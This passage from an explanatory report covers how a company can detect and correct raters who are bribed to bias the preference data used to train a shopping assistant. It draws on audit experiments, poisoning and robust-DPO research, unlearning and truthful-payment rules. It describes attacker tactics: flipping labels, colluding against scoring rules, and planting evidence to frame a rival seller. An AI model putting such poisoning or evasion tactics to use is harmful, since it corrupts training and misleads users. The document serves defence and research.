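The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the particle readings at these plants still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of that difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest readings.

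The experiment cannot show how much of this was due to back-checks, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. Two comparisons, neither randomised, hint at the effects of individual parts. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, and auditors seem to have become more truthful at plants under the old rules after a recent back-check at one of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor who relies on plants for work profits from a reputation for leniency even if someone occasionally checks him, and a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can keep the money and invent the readings.

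Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations under the new ones. Their honesty depended on who hired, paid and checked them, so the shopping company has a reason to change how it hires, pays and checks its raters before it replaces them. It could not copy all of the new rules, though, because it cannot stop X's seller from paying raters on the side, whereas the Gujarat regulator could take over the auditors' pay.

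The regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits could fade if auditors began to collude with their checkers. The company can make such collusion harder by hiding the original label from the checker and choosing checkers whom the seller cannot easily identify.

### How many labels to check

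Some feedback has a right answer that the company can look up. Suppose its raters also mark whether the assistant's claims about products are true, and one supplier has given false labels to 5 items out of 200. If the company checks each label with probability c, it will find at least one of the false ones with probability

1 − (1 − c)⁵

Checking 20% of the labels, as in Gujarat, catches a lying supplier about 67% of the time. To reach 95%, the company would have to check about 45%, or 90 labels. It can also keep checking 20% each round, because a supplier who lies at the same rate for three rounds has a 96% chance of getting caught at least once.

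If the company knows where to look, it needs four checks instead of 90. When all five false labels are among the supplier's ten labels on X, checking four of those ten at random will find at least one false label about 98% of the time. This works only if the company has correctly guessed whose interest the supplier serves.

This arithmetic treats any false label as proof of dishonesty, which is reasonable only if honest suppliers almost never make mistakes. If they are wrong 10% of the time, an honest supplier has about 20 false labels out of 200, and checking 40 will turn up about four, so finding one more or one fewer doesn't help the company judge whether a supplier is dishonest.

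The direction of the errors is more useful. In the earlier example where the X pairs had right answers, flagging every rater with at least four errors out of ten caught 21 paid raters and six honest ones. If the company counts only errors that favour X, the same threshold still catches the 21 paid raters but an average of only 0.5 honest ones, which raises the precision from 77% to 98%. Honest raters make mistakes in both directions, so they are very unlikely to make four in X's favour. The checking takes less work than it may seem, because five raters judge each pair and one back-check is enough to assess all five judgements.

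### Random and targeted checks

Targeted checks find more violations than random ones. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second Gujarat experiment, on the regulator's own inspections of plants. Of the 960 plants in the sample, 481 were randomly assigned extra inspections, according to J-PAL's project summary of the same name. The extra visits doubled the inspection rate but improved compliance only slightly, and they found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose for itself. When it used its own judgement, the regulator visited half the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits. Simulations based on the experiment suggest that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

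This was true even though the regulator had poor information about pollution. The company's suspicions do not have to be very accurate to be worth following. A list on which 40% of the raters are paid is far better than a random draw, in which only about 5% would be.

The company should still check some raters at random, because investigating only the 43 flagged raters would reveal nothing about the eight paid raters among the other 457. A random sample of 50 from those 457 would include at least one of the eight about 60% of the time, and a sample of 100 would do so 86% of the time. Random checks may also reveal a seller missing from the company's table of interests.

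Tax authorities face the same choice. The US Internal Revenue Service runs targeted audits to collect unpaid tax and separate random audits to estimate how much tax people evade and to train the models that choose the targets. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) explains that estimates become biased when earlier findings determine which cases an agency examines next. If the company trained a fraud detector only on raters it already suspected, the detector would learn to repeat those suspicions.

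Random checks also show whether the targeting is fair. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that the tax agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although its selection process did not use race. The researchers could test whether a difference in evasion explained this gap, because random audits record how much tax each person failed to report. When they simulated choosing people by that amount, the gap reversed and the agency would have audited more non-Black taxpayers, as Brown reports for the news service NNPA Newswire.

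The company should likewise compare how often its rules flag raters from different countries and agencies. If the rules flag raters from one country unusually often, the company can use the random checks to see whether those raters also cheat more often.

Getting a second opinion on a rater's work requires nothing from the rater. Random checks of ratings are therefore much less open to a common objection to random tax audits, which is that they burden people who have done nothing wrong.

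### When no answer is right

Back-checks work in Gujarat because a chimney has a true emission level, but a preference comparison often has no correct answer. Honest people split evenly on the X pairs, so a disinterested person will disagree half the time with an honest rater and half the time with a paid one, whether the paid rater always chooses X or only usually does. A second opinion on these pairs therefore cannot show that any single label is wrong, and the rate of disagreement cannot distinguish dishonest raters from honest ones.

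The company has to compare the flagged raters' pattern of choices with that of a panel with no stake in the result instead. It can mix 40 new X pairs, unannounced, into the work of each of the 43 flagged raters and have the panel judge the same pairs. The company keeps the flagged raters' new judgements out of the training data. If the panel chooses X half the time, an honest rater should choose it about 20 times and a paid rater about 32 times.

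Suppose the company sets the threshold at 27. Each of the 17 paid raters has a 98% chance of reaching it, so nearly all of them will. An honest rater has only a 2% chance, so on average about 0.5 of the 26 will. The retest raises the precision from 40% to about 97%. The company should also give the retest to some unflagged raters, for comparison and so that taking part does not mark anyone as a suspect.

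The bar depends on the panel's choices. If the panel's members choose X in 70% of the pairs, we would expect an honest rater to score 28, and 27 would be unremarkable. The panel must also be competent. If its members are guessing, a few experts who can see that X's products are better made would look like bribed raters. Since tastes differ, 1,000 judgements from 100 people are a better guide to ordinary opinion than 1,000 judgements from 25.

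Hiding the test takes many comparisons. Raters normally see X in one pair out of 20, so showing 40 more X pairs at that rate would take 800 comparisons, four times a rater's original workload. Showing X in one pair out of five would cut this to 200, but an alert paid rater might notice the increase.

The retest rules out raters who favored X by chance, but it cannot distinguish paid raters from honest ones who prefer X. Suppose ten of the honest raters are fans who also choose X 80% of the time. About seven of them would be on the original list, and nearly all seven would pass the retest along with the paid raters. Precision would be about 70% instead of 97%, and further retests would not improve it, because the fans would keep choosing X.

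The company can partly separate paid raters from those who sincerely prefer X by looking at what else they like. Someone who prefers X because its jackets are light should also favour light jackets from other brands, whereas a paid rater has no reason to. The company could include pairs in which another brand offers the qualities X is known for. If a rater favours those products too, taste is a good explanation. If he favours only X, he could be paid or loyal to the brand, and the company would need evidence from outside the ratings, such as a shared payment account, to tell which.

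### What a filter does to honest opinion

Removing suspicious raters can change a dataset a great deal even when nobody has cheated. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the less consistent raters, 18.6% of harm verdicts changed, although there was no suggestion that these raters had any stake in the result.

The figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary data. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), the source of the ratings, had 100 people rate how harmful the same 150 requests to an AI system were. Most of the requests were deliberately chosen to be borderline, and when opinion is almost evenly divided, a small change in who votes can reverse the result. Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five, the number of judgements the shopping company collects on each pair. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 requests,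 and using only the less consistent raters changed it on 11. Since filtering in either direction reversed verdicts, the reversals do not show that the filter removed bad judgements.

The measure of consistency has a weakness too. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. But a theme can include both harmless and dangerous requests, so a rater who carefully told them apart would have widely varying scores and could be wrongly classed as inconsistent.

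Some of the disagreement reflected differences between raters. Li and colleagues found that raters with more experience of online abuse tended to judge requests as more harmful, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to judge them as less harmful. These traits and their combinations explained only about 7% of the variation in scores, but they make it hard to dismiss all dissent as error. Ghafouri and colleagues found no distinct group of bad raters. Consistency varied gradually, so any cut-off separates raters who are almost equally consistent.

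To test its filter before using it, the company should list every pair whose majority verdict changes without the flagged raters, then compare that list with the changes from leaving out the same number of raters at random. If the seller's payments explain the flags, the unusual changes should appear only in pairs involving X. If verdicts on tents and cooking pots shift as well, the flagged raters probably share a broader taste, and the filter would be removing an opinion from the data.

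### Down-weighting, exclusion and accusation

How sure the company needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If acting against an honest rater does harm L, and acting against a paid one does good G, action is worthwhile when the probability that the rater is paid exceeds

L / (L + G)

If the harm is a quarter of the benefit, 20% is enough. The company needs 50% if they are equal, and 95% if the harm is 19 times the benefit. Nobody can measure L and G precisely, but the formula shows why different responses should have different thresholds.

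| Action | Harm to an honest rater | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give the rater's judgements on X less weight | Ten opinions count for less | A flag from a test the company chose in advance |
| Stop sending the rater X pairs | Little or no lost pay if other work is available | A flag and a failed retest |
| Remove the rater from all work | Lost income | A failed retest and separate evidence of a connection to the seller |
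| Accuse the rater of taking bribes | Lost income and reputation | Evidence of the payment itself |

By this standard, even a rater who chose X eight times out of ten, with a 27% chance of being paid, might qualify for the first response, which is to give their choices less weight. The company can do this quietly and reverse it later. However, giving less weight to everyone who likes X biases the result against X, a problem the next section discusses.

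Removing all 43 flagged raters would be much harder to justify, because 26 of them are honest. It would also discard good work, since the paid raters judge everything except X as well as anyone. Accusing a rater of taking payment requires a different kind of evidence, because choosing X, however often, doesn't prove that anyone paid for those choices.

Graded penalties can leave small violations undeterred, as happened in Gujarat. The regulator there mostly responded to small violations with letters and citations. Closure warnings and power cuts made up fewer than 10% of its actions against plants at less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70% for those above ten times the limit. When audits became more truthful, the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Similarly, if the company acts only on extreme patterns,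 X's seller can tell his raters to choose X 60% of the time and pay more of them. The pooled tests described earlier address this better than treating individuals more harshly.

Raters also need a way to appeal, ideally to someone who did not run the original test. The company should tell the rater which kind of judgement caused concern and let him offer an explanation it may have missed, such as years spent repairing X's products. It need not reveal the threshold or the test pairs, since knowing them would help the next paid rater avoid detection. Having him judge a fresh set of pairs alongside the panel would be fairer and more useful than asking him to justify particular choices, since people readily defend choices they never made.

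Successful appeals give the company only a rough check on its precision. Some honest raters will find other work instead of appealing, and some paid raters will appeal because they have nothing to lose. If hardly any appeals succeed, the process may be too difficult to use.

### Planted evidence

The company must also consider that someone may plant manipulation for it to find. Suppose the seller of brand Y secretly pays 25 raters to choose X every time and to make the pattern as easy to spot as possible. The ratings would look exactly like those in the original example, and X's seller would be the obvious suspect.

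How much Y's seller gains depends on how the company responds. If it only discards the planted judgements, X's win rate returns to 50% and Y's seller has wasted his money. If it punishes X's seller by recommending X less often, Y's seller has damaged a competitor for the price of 25 raters. The company can remove most of the incentive for this trick by correcting the data without penalising the brand.

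An honest rater or agency is vulnerable in a similar way. For example, Y's seller could sign up his raters through an agency's referral link to make the agency look like the organiser. Shared sign-up records are a good reason to examine the whole group, but they do not show who set it up. A message offering raters money in the name of X's seller is also a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove who sent it, because Y's seller could have written it. Before accusing anyone, the company would have to trace where the money came from.

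## Correcting the data and the model

Once the company confirms that X's seller is paying some of its raters, it has to decide what to do with their judgements and with any model it has already trained on them. It has six main options.

| Option | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete particular labels | The company has evidence about the labels besides which answer won | Losing honest labels that point the same way |
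| Exclude a supplier | Most of the supplier's work is bad, or the company can prove payment | Losing good work on other subjects |
| Reduce weights | Many suppliers are slightly suspicious | The weights depend on a guess about contamination |
| Collect the labels again | The items at stake are few and known | The new suppliers may share the interest |
| Model the distortion | The company knows its direction and rough size | A wrong model makes the error worse |
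| Train in a way that tolerates bad labels | The company can't identify the bad labels | The method may tolerate only random errors |

Excluding X's raters altogether would discard 190 good judgements for every ten suspect ones, so deleting only their judgements on X seems better. Choosing whose judgements to delete is difficult.

### How deletion overshoots

In the careful version of the scheme, the 25 paid raters choose X 80% of the time and the 475 honest ones choose it half the time, so the measured win rate is 51.5% when the true one is 50%. If the company deletes the X judgements of everyone who chose X at least eight times out of ten, the win rate falls to 48.4%, an error of about the same size in the other direction.

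Most honest raters with a score of eight or more got it by chance. The rule removes their ratings, which favour X, but keeps those of honest raters who, equally by chance, chose X only once or twice. Even if the seller had paid nobody, the rule would have produced a win rate of 48.1%. With β at 0.1, the exact solution described earlier would turn an assistant that recommends X in 65% of close cases into one that recommends it in 35%.

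Deleting scores of eight or more and two or fewer gives 50.3%. This works because honest scores are symmetric around five. If honest raters instead prefer X 60% of the time, far more of their scores fall at eight or above than at two or below, and the same rule gives 56.1%. Leaving the data unchanged would have given 61%, which is much closer to the true 60%.

| Correction | Win rate if the truth is 50% | Win rate if the truth is 60% |
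|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| Delete scores of 8 or more | 48.4% | 55.5% |
| Delete 8 or more and 2 or fewer | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| Select on half the judgements, measure on the rest | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Delete flagged raters who fail a retest | 50.2% | 59.9% |
| Weight by the probability of honesty | 50.0% | 60.0% |

The last three corrections don't need honest opinion to be symmetric. To select on half the judgements, the company looks at five of each rater's ten X pairs, drops anyone who chose X in at least four of them, and calculates the win rate from the remaining raters' other five pairs. It then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Dropping lucky raters does no harm, because luck in one half doesn't carry over to the other, but this method would still delete the opinions of sincere fans, whose taste affects both halves.

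The retest, described in the previous section, uses 40 new X pairs. It also separates selection from measurement and removes fewer honest raters. The table uses a threshold of 27 choices for X when the true rate is 50% and 29 when it is 60%.

Weighting uses the probabilities calculated earlier. A rater who chose X eight times out of ten had a 27% chance of being paid, so his X judgements get a weight of 0.73. The weight is 0.41 for nine out of ten and 0.15 for ten out of ten. If the company does this for every score, the reductions add up, on average, to exactly what the paid raters contributed. The accuracy of the result depends on the company's assumptions about the scheme, though a moderate mistake is not disastrous. If it assumes 50 paid raters when there are 25, the win rate comes out at 49.3% instead of 50%.

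### Collecting the labels again

The company could also discard all its data on X and collect new judgements from people who have no stake. There are only 1,000 X pairs, so repeating all 5,000 judgements would add 5% to the original bill. The typical chance error would be 0.7 percentage points, about half the distortion the company is trying to remove.

A smaller collection may not be worthwhile, because with 1,000 new judgements the typical error is 1.6 points, slightly more than the 1.5 points the seller added. But for a brand with only 50 judgements, collecting several hundred new ones is cheap and probably better than any statistical correction.

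### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the company knows how the labels went wrong, it can undo the damage on average without finding the bad ones. The simplest case is random flipping, in which every label has the same chance e of recording the opposite choice. If a share p of people truly prefer answer A, then

observed share = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

The first term counts people who prefer A and whose labels are right, and the second counts people who prefer the other answer and whose labels are wrong. Solving for p gives

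p = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

In the earlier example, raters pressed the wrong button 10% of the time, which turned a true 70% into 66%. The formula recovers the true figure: (0.66 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.70.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build the same correction into training. Write L(A) for the usual loss when the label favours A, which is −log P(A preferred to B), and L(B) for the loss when it favours B. If the recorded choice is A, their corrected loss is

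[(1 − e)L(A) − e L(B)] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose the rater really chose A. The label says A with probability 1 − e and B with probability e, so the average corrected loss is

[(1 − e)²L(A) − e(1 − e)L(B) + e(1 − e)L(B) − e²L(A)] / (1 − 2e)

The terms in L(B) cancel, leaving L(A) multiplied by (1 − 2e)/(1 − 2e). That product equals L(A), the loss the clean label would have given. The correction works for DPO and for training a separate reward model.

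Chowdhury and colleagues show that if a fraction e of the labels are flipped, training needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons to reach the same guarantee. That is about 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

An older method, conservative DPO, adds e L(B) instead of subtracting it. This makes the model less confident in every label, but it doesn't recover the true preference. In the example with slips, it would move the observed 66% to 63%, further from the true 70%.

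### Why this correction fails on the X pairs

The formula assumes that flips towards X are as likely as flips away from it. X's raters altered about 75 of the 5,000 judgements, or 1.5%, all in X's favour. The formula raises the measured win rate from 51.5% to 51.55% with e at 1.5%, and to 51.9% with e at 10%. Correcting for random flips always pushes preferences away from 50%, so it can never remove a lead that the seller created.

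The company needs a formula with a direction in it. Let a be the share of honest choices against X that the seller turned into choices for X. Then

observed share = p + a(1 − p), so p = (observed share − a) / (1 − a)

Honest raters would have chosen against X about 2,500 times, and the seller changed 75 of those choices, so a, the share changed, is 3%. This gives (0.515 − 0.03)/0.97 = 0.50, which is correct. But the company can't learn a from the labels alone, because a true preference for X would produce the same labels. It has to estimate a from a trusted set or a retest.

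### Tests of robust training

Published tests mostly use randomly flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons to train GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews, and each label had a 40% chance of being flipped. The same sentiment classifier supplied the original preferences and scored the results. The corrected method scored 0.99, the same as training on clean labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model first, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

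Other teams have found the correction less dependable. *CompassDPO* (2026) randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and reports that both the corrected and the conservative loss still performed noticeably worse at the higher flip rates.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that a single flip rate is unrealistic because some comparisons are harder to judge than others. Its method uses the first formula above but gives each pair its own flip rate, which a small model predicts from features such as the length of the answers. Training alternates between improving this small model and the language model. If the predicted flip rate exceeds 50%, training treats the label as reversed.

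They simulated flips that depended on the content of each pair, so the corruption was neither uniformly random nor aimed at a topic. With 40% of labels flipped in a dataset called UltraFeedback, they measured how often a 1-billion-parameter model identified the preferred answer in clean test data:

| Training method | No flips added | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
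| Correction with one flip rate | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Correction with a rate for each pair | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

The answers themselves improved less. With 40% of preferences flipped, an AI judge preferred the new method's answers to the starting model's 69.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for ordinary DPO. The gain was larger for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 56.1% to 68.5%.

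The test suited the method because the simulated flips closely followed length, which was available to the small model. The method would probably do little against X's seller, even if the company added a feature for whether a pair involves X. Xu and colleagues deliberately chose features that stay the same when the two answers swap places, so the small model could learn that labels on X pairs are unreliable, but not that the errors favour X.

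*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* is the most direct test of deliberate attacks. Its method gives each pair an impact score, which is β times the distance between the model's numerical descriptions of the two answers. A reversed label can shift training more when this distance is large. The method deletes or gives less weight to the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of labels the defender thinks an attacker could have reversed. The score doesn't depend on which answer won, so the deletion avoids the one-sided selection that went wrong with X's raters.

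The experiments reversed 30% of 160,000 comparisons, a rate the paper calls a severe stress test. They measured how far the resulting model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean labels. When the attack reversed the highest-impact pairs, deletion cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attack chose labels to impose a particular behaviour, adding deletion to a penalty for moving away from the starting model cut the distance by only 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118.

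The smaller number is more relevant here because an interested party wants a particular behaviour. At lower levels of corruption, losing information through deletion could do more harm than the attack. The main experiments used simple models on top of fixed text features, and only preliminary tests used small neural networks.

A company that collects feedback while it trains can also raise the estimated reward of each option by an amount that depends on how much feedback the attacker could have manipulated, as Yang, Lyu and colleagues propose in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*. The learner then keeps trying options that false feedback may have made look bad. They prove that this works against an attacker who can manipulate only a limited amount of feedback, but the company would have to know that limit, and their other evidence comes from simulations.

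A stronger pull towards the starting model also limits the damage. In the shopping example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces X's share of close cases from 65% to 53%. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) suggests, on theoretical grounds, that DPO is harder to move far from its starting point than RLHF with a separate reward model. But a stronger pull also weakens what the model learns from honest feedback.

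### Medians, trimmed means and the error that remains

Instead of averaging judgements, the company could calculate each rater's share of choices for X and combine these shares in a way that limits the influence of extreme raters. A median takes the middle rater. A trimmed mean drops an equal number of raters from the top and bottom and averages the rest. (Medians can also discourage lying, which the next section takes up.)

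With the careful paid raters, the median is 50%, which is correct, but partly by luck. Each rater judges only ten X pairs, so each rater's share is a multiple of 10%, and the median would still be 50% if honest raters chose X 53% of the time. A trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom 5% of raters gives 51.4%, hardly better than the original 51.5%, because many of the paid raters have scores of seven or eight, which are also common among honest raters, and trimming the bottom 5% removes only honest raters.

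Trimming helps more against raters who always choose X, reducing the win rate from 52.5% to 51.8%. These methods are most useful when each supplier has judged many of the items at stake, because honest suppliers then have similar averages and dishonest ones stand out. The company should not take the median within each pair, though, because the median of five votes is the majority vote, which nearly doubled the seller's effect in the original example.

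No method of combining the labels can remove all the error. As noted earlier, 25 raters who always choose X produce the same labels whether they are paid or sincere. The true win rate is 50% if they are paid and 52.5% if they are sincere, so any estimate based only on the labels is wrong by at least 1.25 points in one of the two cases. With 50 such raters, the two possible win rates are 5 points apart and the minimum error is 2.5 points. This minimum grows in proportion to the contamination rate, and collecting more labels from the same raters doesn't reduce it.

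Theory also offers upper limits on the error. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow an attacker to change a share ε of the comparisons in any way, including the answers themselves. Their method has two stages:

1. Fit a reward model, keep the share 1 − ε of comparisons that it explains best, refit the model on those, and repeat until it stops improving.
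2. List the reward models that remain plausible despite the corruption, and train behaviour that does well even under the least favourable of them.

If the data cover every relevant kind of behaviour well, Mandal and colleagues' limit on the loss in performance is nearly proportional to the contamination rate, ε. Under weaker conditions on coverage, the limit grows with the square root or even the fourth root of ε. The difference is large when contamination is low. Leaving aside the other constants, a contamination rate of 1% contributes 0.01 in the best case, 0.1 with a square root and 0.32 with a fourth root. Coverage is likely to be poor for a narrow subject with few comparisons, such as brand X. The proofs also assume that rewards are a linear function of known features, and Mandal and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

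The first stage could backfire on the X pairs. A model fitted to the judgements on X gives a choice for X a probability of 51.5% and a choice against it 48.5%. If the company keeps only the 95% of these judgements with the highest probability under the model, it will delete 250 choices against X, all of them plausible and nearly all honest, and the win rate will rise to 54.2%. The theory allows this because it only limits how large the error can become. A company therefore shouldn't use this kind of trimming on close questions without checking the result against trusted judgements.

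### Repairing a trained model

Cleaning the data doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The most reliable repair is to return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the seller's campaign and retrain on the corrected data. The company also has to retrain the reward model and discard any training answers that the biased models wrote or selected. Otherwise, the preference for X could return.

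Retraining is expensive, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that try to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model. Most of this work concerns privacy, where the developer knows exactly which data to remove. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case in which the developer has found only some of the manipulated data.

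The experiments tested two kinds of manipulation on image classifiers. In one, a small white patch caused the model to put any image in a chosen class. The other, which is closer to false feedback, swapped half the labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. In most tests, the manipulated examples made up 1% of the training data. Retraining from scratch failed to remove the effects even when the developers had found and deleted 80% of the manipulated examples, because the model learned the same thing again from the remaining 20%.

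One unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the effect of the white patch when the developers had identified only 10% of the manipulated images. But it lowered the model's overall accuracy, a loss that *Potion* (2024) describes as severe, and it failed completely on the swapped labels. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods get worse rapidly when developers have identified less than 80% of the manipulated data.

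The shopping company has found about two-thirds of the paid raters, which would be too few by this standard. Its position is probably better than in Goel and colleagues' image experiments, however, because honest raters also judged the X pairs, whereas no clean example in those experiments contradicted the white patch. Results on image classifiers also may not carry over to language models trained on preferences. Deleting the judgements of the raters who failed the retest brings the measured win rate to 50.2%. With β at 0.1, a model retrained from the clean checkpoint would then choose X in about 52% of close cases, down from 65%, so partial removal gives partial repair here.

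Further training of the existing model takes less compute than going back to a checkpoint, and it may be enough for a slight bias, since it gradually weakened planted behaviour in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. But clean feedback on tents and cooking pots would do little to change what the model recommends when X is an option. The company would need trusted judgements on pairs that include X, some favouring X and some favouring the alternative. Training only on choices against X would repeat the one-sided deletion error in another form.

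### Checking the repair

The company needs new questions to test the repair, because a model can improve on the examples that exposed the problem without improving elsewhere. Before it starts, it should set aside some of its trusted judgements and not use them to find the paid raters or choose the correction. If it tries several repairs and keeps the one that scores best, it needs another unused set for the final test.

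Goel and colleagues use unseen examples to measure whether the model is right within the affected subject and still right outside it. For the shopping assistant, the affected subject includes questions that never name X but describe the features it is known for, since the reward model may have learned to favour those features too. Questions outside the affected subject should cover unrelated brands and the assistant's ordinary work.

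With 1,000 new questions on which X and a rival are equally good, the company could easily distinguish the biased model's 65% from 50%, but it would need about 5,000 to distinguish the repaired model's 52% from 50%. The test should have a lower limit as well as an upper one. Otherwise, an assistant that recommends X in only 35% of these cases would pass, even though the correction had left it biased against the seller.

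## Payment and weighting rules that reward truthful feedback

After the company repairs its assistant, X's seller can bribe another 25 raters and start again, so the company would like to make false feedback unprofitable. Whether it can depends on what a rater hopes to gain. Someone who guesses to save effort, or lies to earn a bigger fee, will probably stop if honest work pays better. The accuracy bonus for auditors in Gujarat relied on this idea. Someone who wants to steer the model, or who takes money from a person who does, will stop only if he loses more by lying than he gains from it elsewhere.

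### Paying for agreement

When the company has no right answer to check against, it can compare raters with each other. Suppose raters mark the assistant's claims about products as true or false, and honest raters call 20% of claims false. A second honest rater agrees with the first 40% of the time when the first calls a claim false, and 85% of the time when the first calls it true.

If the company pays $1 whenever two raters agree, a rater who thinks a claim is false expects 40 cents for saying so and 60 cents for saying "true". This encourages him to hide a minority opinion. It also encourages everyone to answer "true" without reading anything, since they would then always agree and earn the full dollar. The table compares this rule with two alternatives. In its first two payment columns, all the other raters are honest.

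| Rule | Thinks "false", says "false" | Thinks "false", says "true" | Average if everyone is honest | Everyone always says "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | $0.40 | $0.60 | $0.76 | $1.00 |
| Peer prediction | $0.76 | $0.70 | $0.85 | $0.98 |
| Agreement, minus agreement on unrelated claims | $0.20 | −$0.20 | $0.08 | $0 |

### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed treating each report as a forecast of what another rater will say. In the example, "false" counts as a forecast that the other rater has a 40% chance of saying "false", and "true" counts as a forecast of 15%. The company then pays for the accuracy of the forecast, for instance with

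payment = 1 − (1 − p)²

where p is the probability the forecast gave to the other rater's actual answer. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects to earn the most by stating what he really believes. A rater who thinks the claim is false believes the 40% forecast, so he expects 76 cents for saying "false" and 70 cents for saying "true".

Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium under this method, which means nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. But always saying "true" is an equilibrium too, and it pays 98 cents instead of 85. The company also has to know the 40% and 15% in advance, and the raters have to expect the same figures. Since honesty earns only six cents more than lying here, the company might need to multiply the payments to make careful reading worthwhile. Miller and colleagues show that this can get raters to put in the right amount of effort.

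### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need to know those probabilities in advance. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The method rewards accurate predictions, and it rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

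Suppose 100 raters judge a claim and 30 call it false. Those 30 predicted that 40% of raters would say "false", and the other 70 predicted 15%, so the average prediction, taken as a geometric mean, is about 20.1%. "False" therefore scores ln(0.30/0.201), or 0.40, while "true" scores −0.09, even though 70% of raters chose it.

The method relies on people tending to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. If raters start from the same expectations and adjust them based on their own opinions, a rater gets the best expected score by answering honestly, even if he knows he is in the minority. The method also needs many raters per question, and the company has only five.

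Collusion can make the rule reward dishonest raters. Suppose all 500 raters judged one X pair and everyone predicted an even split. The 25 raters paid by the seller would raise X's share to 52.5%, making X "surprisingly common". Choosing X would score about +0.05 and choosing the other answer about −0.05, so the company would reward the bribed raters on top of what the seller paid them.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests of the method in which participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying participants according to their scores made their answers more truthful. This is encouraging for careless or boastful answers, but it may not apply to a brand's seller, who has much more at stake than a survey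 participant.

### Subtracting agreement on unrelated items

Later rules are designed to keep raters from earning money by all giving the same answer. In a simple version, the company pays $1 if two raters agree about a claim, then deducts $1 if the first rater's answer matches the second's answer to a different claim. Raters who always say "true" agree as often on different claims as on the same one, so they earn nothing.

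The deduction also protects minority opinions. A rater who thinks a claim is false has a 40% chance of matching another rater's answer to that claim by saying "false", but only a 20% chance of matching an answer to an unrelated claim, so he expects to gain 20 cents. If he says "true", the chances are 60% and 80%, and he expects to lose 20 cents. The company doesn't need to know these probabilities, but each rater must judge several similar claims, and others must be more likely to hold an opinion when one rater honestly holds it.

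Colluders can still beat this rule if they agree on a pattern that varies between claims. Suppose everyone says "false" whenever a claim has an even number of words and "true" otherwise. Their answers will always match on the same claim but only about half the time on different claims, so they earn 50 cents per claim instead of the 8 cents they would earn honestly. Strangers are unlikely to coordinate on word counts, but they might produce a similar pattern by all pasting the claims into the same chatbot.

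In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) aim for a stronger guarantee, that honesty is a rater's best strategy whatever the other raters do. They checked their method in theory and on data from human forecasters, but neither check tests it on people with a reason to lie.

None of these rules helps with the original X pairs, where one rater's honest choice doesn't help predict another's. If the rule simply rewards agreement, a paid rater earns slightly more than an honest one because he also matches the other paid raters.

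### When the bribe is larger than the bonus

The rules are more useful for claims that raters can judge, but the seller can still outbid the company. Suppose he wants 25 raters to mark five false claims about X as true. Under the rule with the deduction, each lie costs a rater 40 cents in expected pay, or $2 for all five. The seller only has to offer each rater slightly more than $2, or about $50 in total.

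The company's incentive costs far more than the seller's bribes, because the company pays every rater. Honest raters earn an average of 8 cents per label, or $8,000 for 100,000 labels. Multiplying the payments by ten would raise the seller's bill to $500 and the company's to $80,000. The company can recover some of this by lowering basic pay, and it can restrict the larger payments to claims about brands in its table of interests. With 5,000 labels on X, the tenfold payments would cost about $4,000. A seller who expects to make $100,000 from extra recommendations would still hardly notice the higher bill. If he opens his own user accounts instead of bribing raters, he loses no pay.

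### Paying people who care about the outcome

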